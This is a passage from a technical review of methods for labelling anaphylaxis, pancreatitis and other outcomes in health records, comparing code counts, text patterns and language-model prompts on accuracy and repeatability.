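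The training site made little difference. On Kaiser's charts, Vanderbilt's model for "anaph" or "epine" words did almost as well as Kaiser's own. On Vanderbilt's charts, every text model did poorly, including those trained there, so local retraining would not have solved the problem. The codes did somewhat better at Vanderbilt, but their lead is uncertain because the confidence intervals for Vanderbilt's code model (0.59 to 0.74) and its best text model (0.52 to 0.68) overlap.

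By contrast, the best F1 score was higher at Vanderbilt (0.85) than at Kaiser (0.81). But the cut-offs that maximised F1 at Vanderbilt excluded only the lowest 4% to 11% of scores. As with the PPV, labelling every reviewed encounter there as anaphylaxis would do almost as well, with an F1 of 0.82.

At Kaiser, the best model had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a PPV of 0.72. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Williamson and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same charts they used to calculate them. A lower cut-off may be more useful for a programme that reviews every suspected case. With the aggregate model, reviewers could discard the lowest-scoring 30% of encounters and still keep 94% of the cases.

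The models did worse on the encounters that matter most for vaccine safety. Among the 40 reviewed Kaiser encounters within two days of a vaccination, the best AUC was 0.77 (0.63 to 0.92), compared with 0.94 among the other 105. Reviewers read all 40, which left no such encounters for the training data, and Williamson and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the choice of training site mattered little.

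### Why the text labels failed at Vanderbilt

Williamson and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the encounters and their notes. Kaiser has no hospital or emergency notes, so a patient treated in a hospital entered the study only if a follow-up visit or message produced at least 500 characters of text. A note written soon after a severe allergic reaction is likely to discuss it. At Vanderbilt, the software searched all the notes from a hospital stay, and anaphylaxis was rarely the focus of the stay. Notes covered ten or more days in 18% of encounters at Vanderbilt and 1% at Kaiser.

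Williamson and colleagues counted negated mentions and did not adjust the concept counts for the amount of text, which may have made the problem worse. A long admission could therefore produce a high count through repetition, for instance if each day's note copied an old allergy history.

At Vanderbilt, 86% of encounters took place in a hospital or emergency department, compared with 61% at Kaiser. About 85% of encounters at each site had an anaphylaxis code, so the share with a code doesn't explain the gap.

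### Reviewers and labels used the same notes

The Kaiser result may also be too favorable to the text labels, because reviewers read only the outpatient, urgent-care and message text from which those labels were derived. Suppose a patient had anaphylaxis in an outside emergency department, and the follow-up note says only that an allergic reaction has resolved. The text label is low, and the reviewer finds no record of the symptoms and rejects the case, so the two agree on the wrong answer. The emergency department's code is correct but counts as a false positive. Cases like this could raise the AUC of the text labels and lower that of the codes.

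Reviewers do seem to have missed some cases, given how few they confirmed. They confirmed 58 of the 145 Kaiser encounters (40%), and the published accuracy figures imply about 37% for the full cohort. In *Improving Identification of Anaphylaxis* (2020), which also used Washington State records, physicians confirmed 64% of events with an anaphylaxis code. If the same rate applied to the 85% of Kaiser encounters with a code, at least 54% of the cohort would be real cases. Part of the gap could come from the two studies selecting events differently, and part from the missing hospital notes.

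However, shared notes don't guarantee agreement. At Vanderbilt, the reviewers and the text labels also drew on the same records, but the labels failed. The Kaiser labels probably contain real information about anaphylaxis, but only a comparison with the outside hospitals' charts would show how much of the 0.931 is real accuracy.

### Rare outcomes in simulated records

Simulated records avoid this problem because researchers know every patient's true status. Hong and colleagues used them to compare PheNorm, MAP and sureLDA at prevalences of 5% and 40%, with strong and weak silver labels. They generated the records in three ways:

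- In the simplified design, each patient has one note. With strong labels, cases average 8 codes and 12 mentions, and non-cases average 2 and 3. With weak labels, everyone averages 5 codes and 7.5 mentions, so the counts carry no information about the disease.
- The sureLDA design comes from that method's original evaluation. It draws the counts from skewed distributions and adds 150 text features that tend to be slightly higher in cases.
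- In the complex design, age, sex, race and medical history affect the risk of disease. With strong labels, these characteristics and the disease affect what the notes mention. The content of the notes then affects the codes.

For each of the 12 combinations, Hong and colleagues generated 2,500 datasets of 10,000 patients, trained the methods on 9,800 and tested them on the other 200. The table gives the average test AUC for PheNorm (with its starting variance set from the data), standard MAP, and sureLDA (starting from that version of PheNorm).

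| Design | Prevalence | PheNorm, strong labels | MAP, strong labels | sureLDA, strong labels | PheNorm, weak labels | MAP, weak labels | sureLDA, weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Simplified | 5% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| sureLDA | 40% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| sureLDA | 5% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
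| Complex | 40% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Complex | 5% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Label quality affected the AUC far more than prevalence did. In the simplified design, PheNorm ranked patients almost perfectly with strong labels at either prevalence, but every method performed near chance with weak labels. The other designs still contained some information when labels were weak, for example in the 150 extra text features.

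SureLDA overfitted in the simplified design, so it did badly even with strong labels. At 40% prevalence, its AUC was 1.00 on the training data and 0.77 on new patients. In the complex design it generalised well and was among the best methods when the labels were strong.

Hong and colleagues consider the complex design with a rare outcome and strong labels to be the most relevant to vaccine safety. PheNorm and sureLDA reached AUCs of 0.94 and 0.95 in that design, but their precision was only 0.46 and 0.53. MAP's precision was 0.20. In a group of 1,000 patients that includes 50 cases, sureLDA would find about 47 of the cases and wrongly flag about 42 other patients.

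The predicted probabilities were inaccurate even when the ranking was good. In the same scenario, PheNorm's probabilities were off by an average of 31 percentage points and sureLDA's by 34. With an outcome this rare, most of the error must come from overestimates, so adding up the probabilities to estimate the number of cases would give far too many.

High probabilities don't mean that a label is good either. In the simplified design with a rare outcome and weak labels, PheNorm with a fixed starting variance was off by 79 percentage points on average, so it gave most patients a high probability of a disease that few had.

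### Epinephrine and lipase as silver labels

Wang and colleagues tested Binary PheNorm on the same 145 Kaiser anaphylaxis charts and on acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas. They compared the AUC of each yes-or-no label on its own with the AUC after Binary PheNorm added information from the rest of the record. The ranges cover three ways of splitting the data into training and test sets.

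| Outcome | Binary label | Label alone | Binary PheNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | Epinephrine mentioned in the notes | 0.793 | 0.891–0.892 |
| Anaphylaxis | Epinephrine given, from structured data | 0.601 | 0.713–0.758 |
| Acute pancreatitis | Lipase above three times the upper limit of normal | 0.736 | 0.805–0.819 |

A structured record of treatment was much worse evidence than a word in a note. Of the encounters that reviewers rejected, 54% had a structured record of epinephrine. Some may have been serious allergic reactions that did not meet the criteria for anaphylaxis. Others may have been real cases that the reviewers could not confirm from the follow-up notes. The mention label also had an advantage because it came from the text that the reviewers read.

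Adding labels did not always improve accuracy. Ordinary PheNorm, using only counts, had an AUC of 0.87 for anaphylaxis. Adding the epinephrine mention raised the AUC to 0.88, but the mention alone had an AUC of 0.89. Williamson and colleagues' aggregate model at Kaiser was also less accurate than its best component. These methods give every label equal weight, so combining a strong label with a weaker one can lower accuracy.

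Combining labels worked better for pancreatitis. Floyd, Bann and colleagues asked trained abstractors and physicians to judge events with a pancreatitis code in data from Kaiser Permanente Northwest. Ordinary PheNorm had an AUC of about 0.75 with codes and text mentions, and 0.86 once the labels included the highest lipase value. Adding the yes-or-no lipase label raised the AUC to between 0.88 and 0.89. The PPVs from this study warrant some caution, because Wang and colleagues report that 179 of 386 reviewed events (46%) were confirmed cases, whereas their accuracy figures imply that about 60% were.

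Bann, Carrell and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Manual and Automated Approaches to Developing Computable Algorithms* (2026), also found that the choice of label mattered greatly for pancreatitis. Their automated algorithm had an AUC of 0.80 when trained on the count of diagnosis codes and 0.88 when trained on the highest lipase value. At a PPV of 90%, the change of label raised sensitivity from 45% to 84%. A custom model, trained on reviewed charts with manually selected features, reached a sensitivity of 92%.

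A much simpler rule, a lipase value of at least three times the upper limit of normal, did nearly as well. Clinicians had noticed during chart review that such values usually identified real cases. Bann and colleagues report a sensitivity of 92% and a PPV of 85% for this rule. Using data from the same project, Wang and colleagues report a sensitivity of only 50% and a PPV of 97% for an almost identical rule. The two groups may have handled laboratory results differently, for example when a patient had none. It would be unwise to rely on either study's figures until the discrepancy is resolved.

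Labels based on lipase match reviewers' labels partly because case definitions for pancreatitis commonly use the same lipase threshold. This overlap is less worrying than the shared notes at Kaiser, because a high lipase value is part of the evidence for the disease, whereas a follow-up note may omit what happened in the hospital.

### Imitating reviewers with related diagnoses

Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *On using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms*, tried to reproduce a chart review using diagnosis codes alone. They were filling gaps in the allostatic load index, a measure of wear and tear on the body, rather than labelling a clinical outcome. The index is the share of ten measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, that are in an unhealthy range.

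When a measurement was missing, reviewers looked in the chart for a related diagnosis. For example, if a patient had diabetes, reviewers counted a missing haemoglobin A1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) as unhealthy. Reviewing 100 patients took 100 hours.

The algorithm instead matched search terms to the descriptions of each patient's diagnosis codes. Lotspeich and colleagues began with 20 terms from clinicians and then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to suggest more. Among the 100 reviewed patients, 413 measurements were missing:

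| Method | Values recovered |
|---|---|
| Chart reviewers | 45 |
| Clinicians' terms | 51 |
| Language model's terms, without the clinicians' examples | 3 |
| Language model's terms, with the clinicians' examples | 55 |
| Terms with examples, after clinicians removed unsuitable codes | 45 |

The final algorithm and the reviewers each recovered 45 values, but not the same ones. The algorithm recovered 28 values of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and the reviewers only 10, so at least 18 of the algorithm's values had no counterpart in the chart review. One cause was the search term "infection", which matched diagnoses that the reviewers considered irrelevant, such as urinary tract infections. Removing unsuitable codes reduced but did not eliminate the problem. The reviewers also recovered values that the algorithm missed, including three for serum albumin, for which the algorithm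 had no search terms.

Disputed values mattered more when Lotspeich and colleagues applied the algorithm to all 1,000 patients in the study. It filled in 531 of 4,009 missing values, including 327 for C-reactive protein. The algorithm can mark a missing value as unhealthy but never as healthy, so any value it fills in wrongly raises the patient's index. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can replace reviewers, because the two must agree on individual patients.

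### Which outcomes, sites and labels work best

An outcome is easier to label if its definition includes something the record measures directly, such as lipase for pancreatitis. Anaphylaxis is harder because it depends on which organs were affected and how quickly, which clinicians mostly describe in words. The Sentinel Initiative's *Improving Methods of Identifying Anaphylaxis for Medical Product Safety* lists other difficulties: the condition is rare, its diagnosis is complex, and a code may mean only that a clinician wanted to rule it out.

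A label also has to distinguish cases from non-cases among the patients under consideration. All the candidates for pancreatitis and about 85% of those for anaphylaxis already had a code for the condition. Counting codes could therefore add little, which helps explain why the code-based models were mediocre. The same counts might do much better in a general population, where most patients have no such code.

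For text labels, it matters most whether a site's notes focus on the event. Long hospital records give a reviewer more information, but they also contain more mentions unrelated to the current illness. Counting words is therefore more promising for short records about a single episode than for long admissions. This conclusion rests mainly on one outcome at two sites, so it needs testing elsewhere.

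*Scalable Phenotyping for Safety Outcomes* (Williamson, 2022) lists as an open question when a model can be used in a new setting without another gold-standard evaluation. The anaphylaxis study suggests that a trained model can be reused, but that its accuracy has to be measured again in each new setting. Vanderbilt's models worked at Kaiser although they had failed at Vanderbilt. Kaiser's best model fell from 0.931 at Kaiser to 0.553 at Vanderbilt, and nothing in Kaiser's own results indicated that it would.

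## How do regular expressions and language models label a note, and how repeatable are they?

A regular expression is a search pattern, and software finds every place in a note where the text matches it. A language model receives the note with written instructions and generates an answer. A regular expression returns the same matches every time it is run on the same note, but a language model's answer can change with the wording of the instructions, the permitted answers and the model version, and sometimes between identical requests.

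### A pattern applied to a short note

Suppose a patient visits a clinic two days after a wasp sting, and a researcher wants to know whether this episode was anaphylaxis. The doctor's note has five lines:

1. Wasp sting 12 May. Hives, wheeze and BP 82/50 within ten minutes. ED diagnosed anyphylaxis, gave epinephrine.
2. No signs of anaphylaxis today.
3. Mother had anaphylaxis after penicillin.
4. Past history: anaphylaxis after peanuts, 2009.
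5. Allergies: peanut (anaphylaxis 2009). No reactions since.

The doctor copied line 5 from a note written in March, when it was still true. The correct label is positive because of line 1.

Williamson and colleagues searched their notes for `\banaph\w*`. The `\b` marks the edge of a word, `anaph` matches those exact letters, and `\w*` matches any letters that follow, so the pattern finds "anaphylaxis", "anaphylactic" and "anaphylactoid". In the invented note it finds four words, one in each of lines 2 to 5, and none of them refers to the wasp sting. It misses line 1 because the misspelling there changes the third letter. The pattern would still match a word misspelled after `anaph`, such as "anaphalaxis".

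The pattern labels this note correctly if one match is enough for a positive label, but it does so for the wrong reasons. If the number of matches matters, this note looks like stronger evidence than a clear note that mentions the current reaction once.

### What negation and section rules add

Context rules check for trigger words around each match. ConText, an algorithm that Harkema and colleagues published in 2009, uses them to determine whether a finding is absent, concerns someone other than the patient, or is in the past. A trigger such as "no" applies to the words after it, up to the end of the sentence or a word such as "but". Section rules use headings the same way, so everything under "Past history" counts as past.

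| Line | Bare pattern | With context rules | Evidence about this episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no match | no match | describes anaphylaxis |
| 2 | match | removed as negated | none, because it describes today |
| 3 | match | removed as another person's | none |
| 4 | match | removed as past | none |
| 5 | match | removed as past | none, and "no reactions since" is out of date |
| Label | positive | negative | positive |

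The rules handle every match correctly, but the label is now wrong because the pattern misses the true mention. The false matches had hidden this error. A researcher could widen the pattern to `\ban[ay]ph\w*`, which catches this misspelling but might miss others. Williamson and colleagues' other pattern, `\bepine\w*`, would find "epinephrine" in line 1, but it would not find "EpiPen" or "adrenaline".

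Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested automated labelling on real notes in *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline*. Rett syndrome is a rare disorder of brain development, and trofinetide is a drug that treats it and can cause diarrhoea. Clinicians reviewed 183 six-month periods in 56 patients and found drug-related diarrhoea in 47 of the periods. The published accuracy figures imply that a simple keyword search flagged 156 periods, 44 of them correctly. Filtering out negated and historical mentions removed 13 false positives, but also 4 true positives.

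That left 99 false positives. Notes often mention diarrhoea without denying it, for example as a possible side effect or a problem that treatment has controlled, and a negation rule doesn't remove these mentions. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, a review by Chen, He and colleagues (2026), concludes that regular expressions work well on notes with a rigid template but handle uncertainty, timing and facts spread over several paragraphs poorly.

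### What a language model has to do

Labelling a note with a language model usually takes three steps:

1. **Select the text.** A short note fits into the prompt whole. From a long record, software first retrieves the passages that seem relevant, by keyword or by similarity to the question.
2. **Apply a written definition.** For anaphylaxis, the prompt might ask for a sudden reaction, in this patient and this episode, that involves the skin together with breathing trouble or low blood pressure.
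3. **Return a fixed format.** The model picks a label from a closed list, often with a supporting quotation, and software rejects replies that do not fit.

*SHREC* (Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to find record entries about breathing support. Two clinicians wrote the definitions, the prompt led the model through a series of questions, and software extracted a YES or NO from the last answer. Palacios and colleagues sent each note that passed a keyword filter to Claude Opus 4.6 twice, once with a prompt that cast the model as an expert in clinical text and once with a prompt that cast it as a medical specialist. They counted a note as positive only if both answers were YES.

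A capable model that receives the whole invented note should label it positive, because the hives, wheeze and low blood pressure in line 1 meet the definition even without the misspelled diagnosis. But if the first step uses `\banaph\w*` to select sentences, the model receives only lines 2 to 5 and would probably label the note negative. The language model can't recover cases that the keyword filter misses. Palacios and colleagues' filter for diarrhoea kept 7,111 of 91,453 notes, and the model never received the rest.

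### Typical errors of language models

Language models can infer conditions that a note doesn't mention. For instance, a model may label a patient who takes metformin as diabetic, although the drug has other uses. *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records* (Wals Zurita, Miras del Rio and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with physicians on 250 Spanish reports of cancer patients' medical histories. The physicians tended to miss conditions in the reports, while the models more often added conditions that were not stated. Some of these inferences were correct. Both models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but a prompt still has to specify whether inference is allowed.

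The answer can also depend on which passage the model uses. In Suzuki (2026), *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, a model had to judge whether a study of blood glucose meters had tested at least two meters, with ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run it cited a study with ten meters and marked the requirement as met. In another it cited a different study in the same document, with five meters and two replicates each, and marked the requirement as not met. In three further runs it could not decide. A long hospital record may describe several reactions on different dates, which gives a model many passages to choose from.

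Asking for a quotation makes an unsupported answer easier to spot, but not every model provides an exact one. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models back their clinical claims with exact quotes. Over three rounds, GPT-4.1 mini scored 35% to 39% for verbatim quotation, and GPT-5.4 scored about 98%. Even an exact quotation can mislead, since a model could copy "No reactions since" from line 5 of the invented note and answer no.

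### Changing the prompt, the answers and the model

Changing the definition in the prompt can change many labels. Palacios and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the same model flagged about 72 of the 183 periods when the prompt specified any documented diarrhoea, and about 42 when it specified severe diarrhoea. That difference was intended, but labels may also change between prompts meant to specify the same outcome, which would be more worrying.

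*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database from one US hospital. For each summary, a language model answered 17 questions, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function), lived alone or had seen the palliative care team. The possible answers were "yes", "no" if the note explicitly ruled the finding out, and "not documented" if the note didn't mention it. The model also chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories.

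Murin wrote three prompts for this task. Prompt A gives detailed instructions in prose. Prompt B tells the model to find the relevant text first and answer only from that. Prompt C is a numbered questionnaire. Murin ran all three on the same 1,500 summaries with both the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4, then merged the "no" and "not documented" answers, without rerunning the models, to see how much the distinction mattered.

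The table shows the median kappa for the 17 questions and the share of summaries whose main reason for admission changed. The small model's figures for the admission reason come from a larger pool of 6,500 summaries.

| What changed | Kappa, three answers | Kappa, "no" and "not documented" merged | Different admission reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, small model | 0.69 | 0.81 | 26–32% |
| Prompt, full model | 0.68 | 0.91 | 11–12% |
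| Model, same prompt | 0.32–0.43 | 0.68–0.70 | 46–48% |

Switching models changed the labels more than rewording the prompt did. According to Murin, it affected the admission reason several times as much. That is true of the full model, but the gap is narrower for the small model, where rewording alone changed the reason in more than a quarter of summaries. The small model was also less specific, with 44% of its category assignments going to catch-all categories such as "other", compared with 26% for the full model.

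When prompts disagreed, one of the answers was usually "not documented". In the pool of 6,500 summaries, 69% of disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", 29% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". Researchers who only need to know whether a finding is present can therefore avoid much of the disagreement by merging "no" and "not documented".

Murin suspects that the three-way choice causes the disagreement, because it requires a distinction that the model does not draw consistently. Differences between the prompts' instructions probably contribute too. If a patient had delirium but no dementia, prompt A requires "no" to the question about chronic cognitive impairment. Prompt B allows either "no" or "not documented", and prompt C allows "no" only if the note explicitly rules the impairment out. Even a model that followed all three prompts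 exactly would therefore give different answers for some notes.

The larger model was not always more consistent. For acute kidney injury, the kappa between prompts was 0.40 lower for the full model than for the small one when there were three possible answers, but 0.06 higher once Murin merged "no" and "not documented". The full model must therefore have switched between those two answers more often from prompt to prompt, although one passage of the paper attributes that confusion to the small model.

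The kappas between prompts may also be inflated. Early in the study, prompt C often disagreed with the other two, so Murin had the full model rewrite it. This cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Prompt C now includes an instruction not to answer "no" merely because a hospital stay looks uncomplicated. That instruction may be sound, but nobody checked the charts to see whether prompts A and B had been right.

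### Three prompts, a code and a pattern for acute kidney injury

Murin also compared the labels for acute kidney injury in the 6,500 summaries with a diagnosis code and with a pattern that matches "AKI", "acute kidney injury", "acute renal failure" or "ARF". The three language-model variants in this comparison are the same small model given three different prompts.

The model labelled 14.4% to 16.6% of the summaries positive, depending on the prompt, and the code was present in 15.4%. The labels from each prompt had a kappa of 0.77 to 0.78 with the code, which at these rates means the two agreed on about 94% of summaries. The regular expression matched only 3.5% of summaries.

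In 5,226 summaries, none of the five sources was positive. In 150, the code was present but all three prompts were negative. Some of these patients may have had a kidney injury that the summary did not mention, and in others the code or the model may have been wrong. In another 103, all three prompts were positive but there was no code. These could be real cases that the coders missed or errors that the prompts share. Distinguishing between these explanations requires chart review.

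The pattern found no match in at least three-quarters of the summaries that each prompt labelled positive, which is puzzling because it includes the condition's standard name and abbreviation. The model may have inferred kidney injury from rising creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), the summaries may use other wording, or the search may have missed phrases split across a line break. Reading a few dozen of these summaries would show which explanation is right.

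Murin describes the patterns as highly specific, but that claim also needs to be checked by chart review. The pattern for kidney injury has no negation rule, so "no AKI" counts as a match. "ARF" is also ambiguous because it can mean acute renal failure or, as Pungitore and colleagues use it, acute respiratory failure.

### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Three prompts to one model can produce the same errors, so agreement between their labels doesn't show that the labels are correct. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients have acute kidney injury. With every prompt, the model misses the same 30 mild cases and labels the same 40 patients with chronic kidney disease as acute cases. The three sets of labels agree perfectly (kappa of 1), but their sensitivity is only 80% (120 of 150) and their PPV is 75% (120 of 160).

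Something similar probably happened with fractures in Murin's study. When a fracture was the main coded diagnosis, the small model assigned the fracture category in only about 9% of cases. The small model more likely used the category too rarely under all three prompts than, as Murin interprets it, codes and summaries captured different things. On the same 1,500 summaries, fractures made up 0.3% of the small model's category assignments and 2.9% of the full model's.

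Murin combined the prompts' answers with the codes and patterns by data programming, which can overestimate the accuracy of sources that make the same mistakes, as three prompts to one model may. Murin then chose prompt A, which came closest to the combined labels, to process all 331,793 admissions in the database. Prompt A had contributed to those labels, so its close match is weak evidence that it was the most accurate. Murin acknowledges this circularity and states that agreement between prompts measures stability, not correctness.

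Requiring two answers to match does not guarantee an accurate label. In Palacios and colleagues' pipeline, experts did not consistently judge labels to be more accurate for findings on which the two prompts agreed more often.

Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because if two reasonable prompts give different labels for the same note, either at least one label is wrong or the definition doesn't determine the label.

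### Repeating the same request

Murin set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word, and concluded that chance played no part in the disagreements. But identical requests can produce different answers even at this setting. Providers process requests from many users in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

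Some models no longer accept the setting. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected it through Amazon's Bedrock service in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing personal details from clinical notes. Fixing the seed, the number that controls random choices, does not guarantee identical answers either, according to *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, a review of clinical information extraction.

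For a simple question about a single note, labels can vary little between runs. Palacios and colleagues did three identical runs on 2,260 notes that mention diarrhoea and found that 7 to 9 labels, or about 0.4%, differed between runs. This difference is far smaller than the effect of changing the definition.

Repeatability looks worse when each report needs many answers. Wals Zurita and colleagues ran their 250 reports ten times over ten days. GPT-4 returned identical results in all ten runs for 76% of the reports and GPT-3.5 for 59%. But each report had 14 fields, and its results counted as identical only if no field changed in any run. If the fields changed independently, 76% would mean that about 98% of GPT-4's individual answers stayed the same in all ten runs.

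Individual labels can change between runs even when the overall score barely does. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) reports that F1 scores varied little over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.70 percentage points. However, F1 can stay the same if one label changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right. Such changes hardly affect an estimate of average accuracy, but they can change who enters a study if the labels are used to select patients.

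Kappa can also understate repeatability. In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, three runs of GPT-4 gave identical results for 84% of structured reports, yet kappa was −0.005. Almost every output fell into the same category, so chance would produce about as much agreement. For a rare outcome, it is better to report both kappa and the number of labels that changed between runs.

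Suzuki's test on device documents is the broadest, covering seven commercial models, each through two services. Each of the 14 combinations received the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days. Within a day, a combination changed its label for between 0 and 18 prompts. Over both days, 12 of the 14 changed at least one label. The passages quoted as evidence changed more often than the labels. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its label for 11 prompts and its passages for 23. A reviewer who checks the evidence for a label may therefore see different passages on another day.

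These prompts ran to as many as 500,000 characters and asked for difficult judgements, so the rates for short clinical notes will probably differ. But the cause is not specific to these documents. Suzuki also ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, with a software feature that makes the output independent of batching. All 700 outputs were identical, character for character. When Suzuki turned the feature off and sent eight requests at a time, the output varied for 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied for 5. The feature made the run 18% slower.

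### When the model or the notes change

A hospital that runs its own model can keep the same version indefinitely. To get repeatable output, it must also keep the same type of graphics processor and the same software settings, because Suzuki found that changing either altered the output. Users of a commercial service can keep a version only as long as the provider offers it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down a version of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which gives a project that labels patients with this model three months to finish or switch to another.

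In Murin's comparison, two models given the same prompt produced different admission reasons for almost half of the summaries, which gives some idea of how much a forced switch could change the labels. It probably overstates the effect, because the two models differed greatly in size, and a newer version of similar size might agree more closely with the old one.

*Auditing a Moving Target* describes how OpenAI has changed the way it serves a model without changing the model's name or saying when it did so. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each day, but one or two of its 70 labels differed between the days. Repeating the runs on a single day would have missed this difference.

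A regular expression can start to miss cases when the way notes are written changes, even if the pattern itself stays the same. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) examined an update to an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. The new version organised the notes differently and made them more concise. If a scribe stops repeating old allergies in every note, the number of "anaph" matches falls although the patients are no different. A cut-off for the number of matches, chosen on the older notes, may then miss real cases. Running the pattern again on the same notes would not reveal the problem, because it would return the same matches.

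## Which is more accurate, a regular expression or a language model?

Which is more accurate depends mainly on how clinicians record the information. If they write it in a standard form, such as a score or a dose, a carefully developed regular expression can come close to or beat a language model's accuracy, and it runs far faster. If the label depends on the surrounding text, language models are usually more accurate, and several released in 2025 or later come close to clinicians. However, many published comparisons are uneven because the researchers put much more work into one method than the other.

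### Values in a regular format

Four studies ran rules and language models on the same text to extract one kind of value:

- BI-RADS scores, the categories from 0 to 6 in which radiologists summarise breast examinations, in *A Comparative Performance Analysis of Regular Expressions and an LLM-Based Approach*;
- the date of a diabetes diagnosis, which Jolivet, Degardin and colleagues (2026), in *Large language and rule-based models for diabetes diagnosis date extraction*, looked for in French notes;
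- the daily dose in a prescription's free-text instructions, which Haaker, Choi and colleagues, in *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures*, extracted for patients with heart failure;
- two pressure measurements that show how much a narrowed heart artery restricts blood flow, which Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, extracted from Portuguese reports.

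| Value | Sample | Language model | Score, rules | Score, model | Time or cost, rules | Time or cost, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS score | 199 labelled reports | Rombos (14 billion parameters) | 89.2% accuracy | 87.7% accuracy | 0.06 seconds | 1,687 seconds |
| Diabetes diagnosis date | 200 test notes | MedGemma 27B | F1 0.86 | F1 0.94 | 0.01–0.02 seconds per note | 0.2–2.0 seconds per note |
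| Daily dose | 29,896 prescriptions | GPT-4o | F1 0.95 | F1 0.98 | free | $25 |
| Coronary measurements | 1,342 reports | Llama 3 8B | F1 0.78 | F1 0.88 | – | – |

For BI-RADS scores, the difference in accuracy is about three reports and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The two methods made different kinds of error. The language model tended to give common scores, particularly 2 (a benign finding), while the regular expressions more often returned "unclear". An "unclear" is easier to deal with because a person can look up those reports, whereas nothing in the output distinguishes a wrong 2 from a correct one.

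For diabetes dates, the model's advantage was greatest when the note gave the date indirectly, as in "diabetic for ten years". The best F1 for such dates was 1.00 for a language model and 0.82 for the rules. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, came within 0.01 of MedGemma's overall score. At the speeds in the table, the rules would process a million notes in three to six hours on ordinary processors, while a language model would take between 2 and 23 days on two high-end graphics processors. Jolivet and colleagues consider the gain over well-tuned rules modest.

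GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found more of the prescription doses, but RxSig, the regular-expression tool, was right more often when it returned a dose. Haaker and colleagues prefer RxSig because a wrong dose is worse than a missing one and because RxSig costs nothing to run. The cost difference matters little at this scale, since GPT-4o cost less than a third of a cent per prescription.

The coronary reports show how patterns can fail even on plain numbers. Fifteen cardiologists wrote them over nearly 12 years, each in their own style. The patterns detected 73% of the 1,820 measurements and the model detected 89%, a difference of about 290. Some of the missed values were typing errors, such as ",93" for 0.93 or "089" for 0.89, which the models corrected. At least one correction looks wrong, because ",099" became 0.099 when 0.99 is a far more plausible measurement.

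### Patients' notes about exercise

Regular expressions outperformed a language model most clearly in a study of an Austrian telehealth programme in which people with diabetes send short messages in German. Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients*, extracted details of physical activity from 1,000 of these messages. They wrote 54 patterns for types of activity alone and compared the results with those of Mistral-7B, a small language model run on their own computers.

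| Detail | F1, patterns | F1, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the note concerns activity | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Type of activity | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Duration | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Distance | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Heart rate | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Patients wrote these details in much the same way. For instance, they almost always gave heart rate as a range followed by "Puls". The language model tended to extract details that were not in the notes. It reported a distance in 84 notes that had none, often by mistaking another number for kilometres, whereas the regular expressions did so in 2. It also read "6, 73 Km" as 673, and inferred cycling from a note that gave only a distance and a time, despite an instruction to extract only what the note stated.

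The model took about 140 times as long to run as the patterns, if both published times refer to the same number of notes, which is unclear from the paper. But Wiesmüller and colleagues spent much longer developing the patterns than the prompts, and the patterns required detailed knowledge of the data.

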